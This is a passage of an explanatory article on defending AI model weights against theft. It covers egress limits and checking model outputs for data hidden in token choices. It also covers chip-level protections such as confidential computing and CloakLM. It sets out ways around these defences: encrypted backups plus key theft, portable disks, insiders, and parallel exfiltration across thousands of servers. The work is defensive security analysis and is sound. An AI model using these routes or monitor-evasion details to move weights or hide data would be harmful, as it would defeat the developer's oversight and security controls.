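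Some differences have innocent causes. Computers round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends partly on how busy the chips are. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can determine which one the model picks. The researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of the points in the answers, only one continuation ever appeared.

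The checking server estimates how likely each token was, given the seed and normal rounding errors, and accepts those above a threshold. If it would accept *A₁* different tokens at the first position, *A₂* at the second and so on, then

*hidden bits ≤ log₂ A₁ + log₂ A₂ + … + log₂ Aₙ*

A thief can't hide any data at a position with only one acceptable token, because log₂ 1 is zero. Without checks, the thief could choose freely from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and hide 16.6 bits at each position. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the average falls to 0.02 bits per position.

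The researchers tested four open-weight models of 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts. With the largest model, a thief avoiding detection could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity to carry data, slowing the theft more than 200-fold. In their example, a thief who could otherwise take a 1-terabyte model in a day would need more than 200 days. The example leaves out compression. A thief who shrank the weights sixteenfold would need only about 13 days.

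The false alarm rate is unclear, because the paper gives it as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. At 1%, the system would wrongly flag about five tokens in every 500-token answer. At 0.01%, it would wrongly flag one token in about every 20 such answers, which would be much easier for a security team to work with.

Checking an answer costs less than generating it, because the server can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Only a sample needs checking. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, picking 460 at random gives a 99% chance of including at least one. Developers also have a commercial reason to pay for the checks, which reveal software faults that corrupt answers.

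The 200-fold figure applies only to a thief who tries to stay hidden. One who doesn't mind setting off the alarm can send data as fast as the egress limit allows until somebody stops the transfer. A developer therefore needs both the egress limit and the alarm, and staff who can respond quickly.

The guarantee also holds only if the checking server is honest and the attacker cannot alter the records, influence the random numbers or predict which answers the server will check. The server holds another copy of the model, which someone could steal. Rinberg and colleagues suggest letting almost nothing out of it except its verdicts, which is practical because it doesn't serve customers.

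### Protecting weights inside the chips

Egress limits are designed for an attacker who has already reached the weights. Hardware can make the weights harder to reach. Confidential computing uses protected areas of a chip to keep a machine's other software, and even its owner, from reading the model while it runs. *AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing fourth in importance among measures for AI security, and a purpose-built, tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

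Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CLOAKLM* that current confidential computing controls who may read an AI chip's memory but doesn't encrypt the contents, so someone with physical access could still recover the weights. They also put the delay added by confidential computing at roughly 10% to 20%, enough to discourage companies that compete on speed. Thiergart and colleagues add that current systems can't prevent an attacker from combining several permitted operations to get data out.

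Jain and colleagues built CloakLM, software that scatters and shuffles a model's weights in a chip's memory. The model can still locate them and runs at nearly full speed, but someone who copies the raw memory gets a jumble. The researchers describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". An attacker who takes over the serving computer's operating system can find out where the pieces are.

### Ways around the limit

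A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. The 2-terabyte model fits on an ordinary portable drive, and at one bit per weight it would take up only 125 gigabytes. The SL5 draft requires large transfers to travel on encrypted disks, which leaves some of this risk in place, but a thief who steals a disk still needs the key.

Encryption keys are a weak point on the network as well. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a less protected system and then needs only the key from the main one. A key can be as short as 32 bytes, which would pass through any usable egress limit in an instant. Every system that holds a copy of the weights therefore needs a limit, including the backup system and those that developers use to test and adjust models.

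A company has to send weights to new data centres and store backups, so it authorises some employees to move weights. An insider with that authority can use the approved route around the limit. Requiring two people to approve each transfer makes this harder, but both could be deceived about where the file is going.

Egress limits also do little against distillation or the theft of training methods, because neither involves moving the weights.

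### Why a popular model is harder to protect

Slowing a theft is enough if the model would be out of date by the time the thief had all of it. Suppose the thief can compress the trillion-weight model to one bit per weight. To make the theft take four months, roughly the time open-weight models need to catch up, the developer would have to limit outgoing traffic to about 1 gigabyte a day. That is enough text for about 35,000 people to read ten pages each a day, or 350,000 people if the developer compresses the text tenfold.

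A service with 100 million users can't work within that limit, so it has to rely on other defences, such as checking answers and detecting fake accounts, to keep a thief from using most of the traffic. Voice and video make this much harder because they use much more data than text and the checking method in the 2025 study was designed for text.

Limiting each server's traffic isn't enough if a thief controls many servers. A thief who controls 10,000 could take a different 200-megabyte piece of the model from each and, at 1 megabyte a second per server, have the whole model in less than four minutes. The developer therefore needs to limit the data centre's total traffic. If it has several data centres, the limit has to cover their combined traffic, because a thief could take a different part of the model from each.

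Many of those servers belong to other companies. Jain and colleagues point out that weights usually stay in a few closely managed clusters during training, but once the model is on sale they sit unchanged for long periods on rented machines at many sites. The developer has to trust each cloud company to enforce the limit and to keep other customers away from the hardware.

A developer can reduce the conflict by separating the language model from the systems that produce sound and pictures. Brown and colleagues suggest limiting the data that passes between them, so that the servers with the valuable weights send out only text even when the customer receives video. This works only if the language model doesn't produce the sound and pictures itself. If only the developer's staff use a model, the limit can be far lower, because their questions and answers can stay inside the company's closed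 network.
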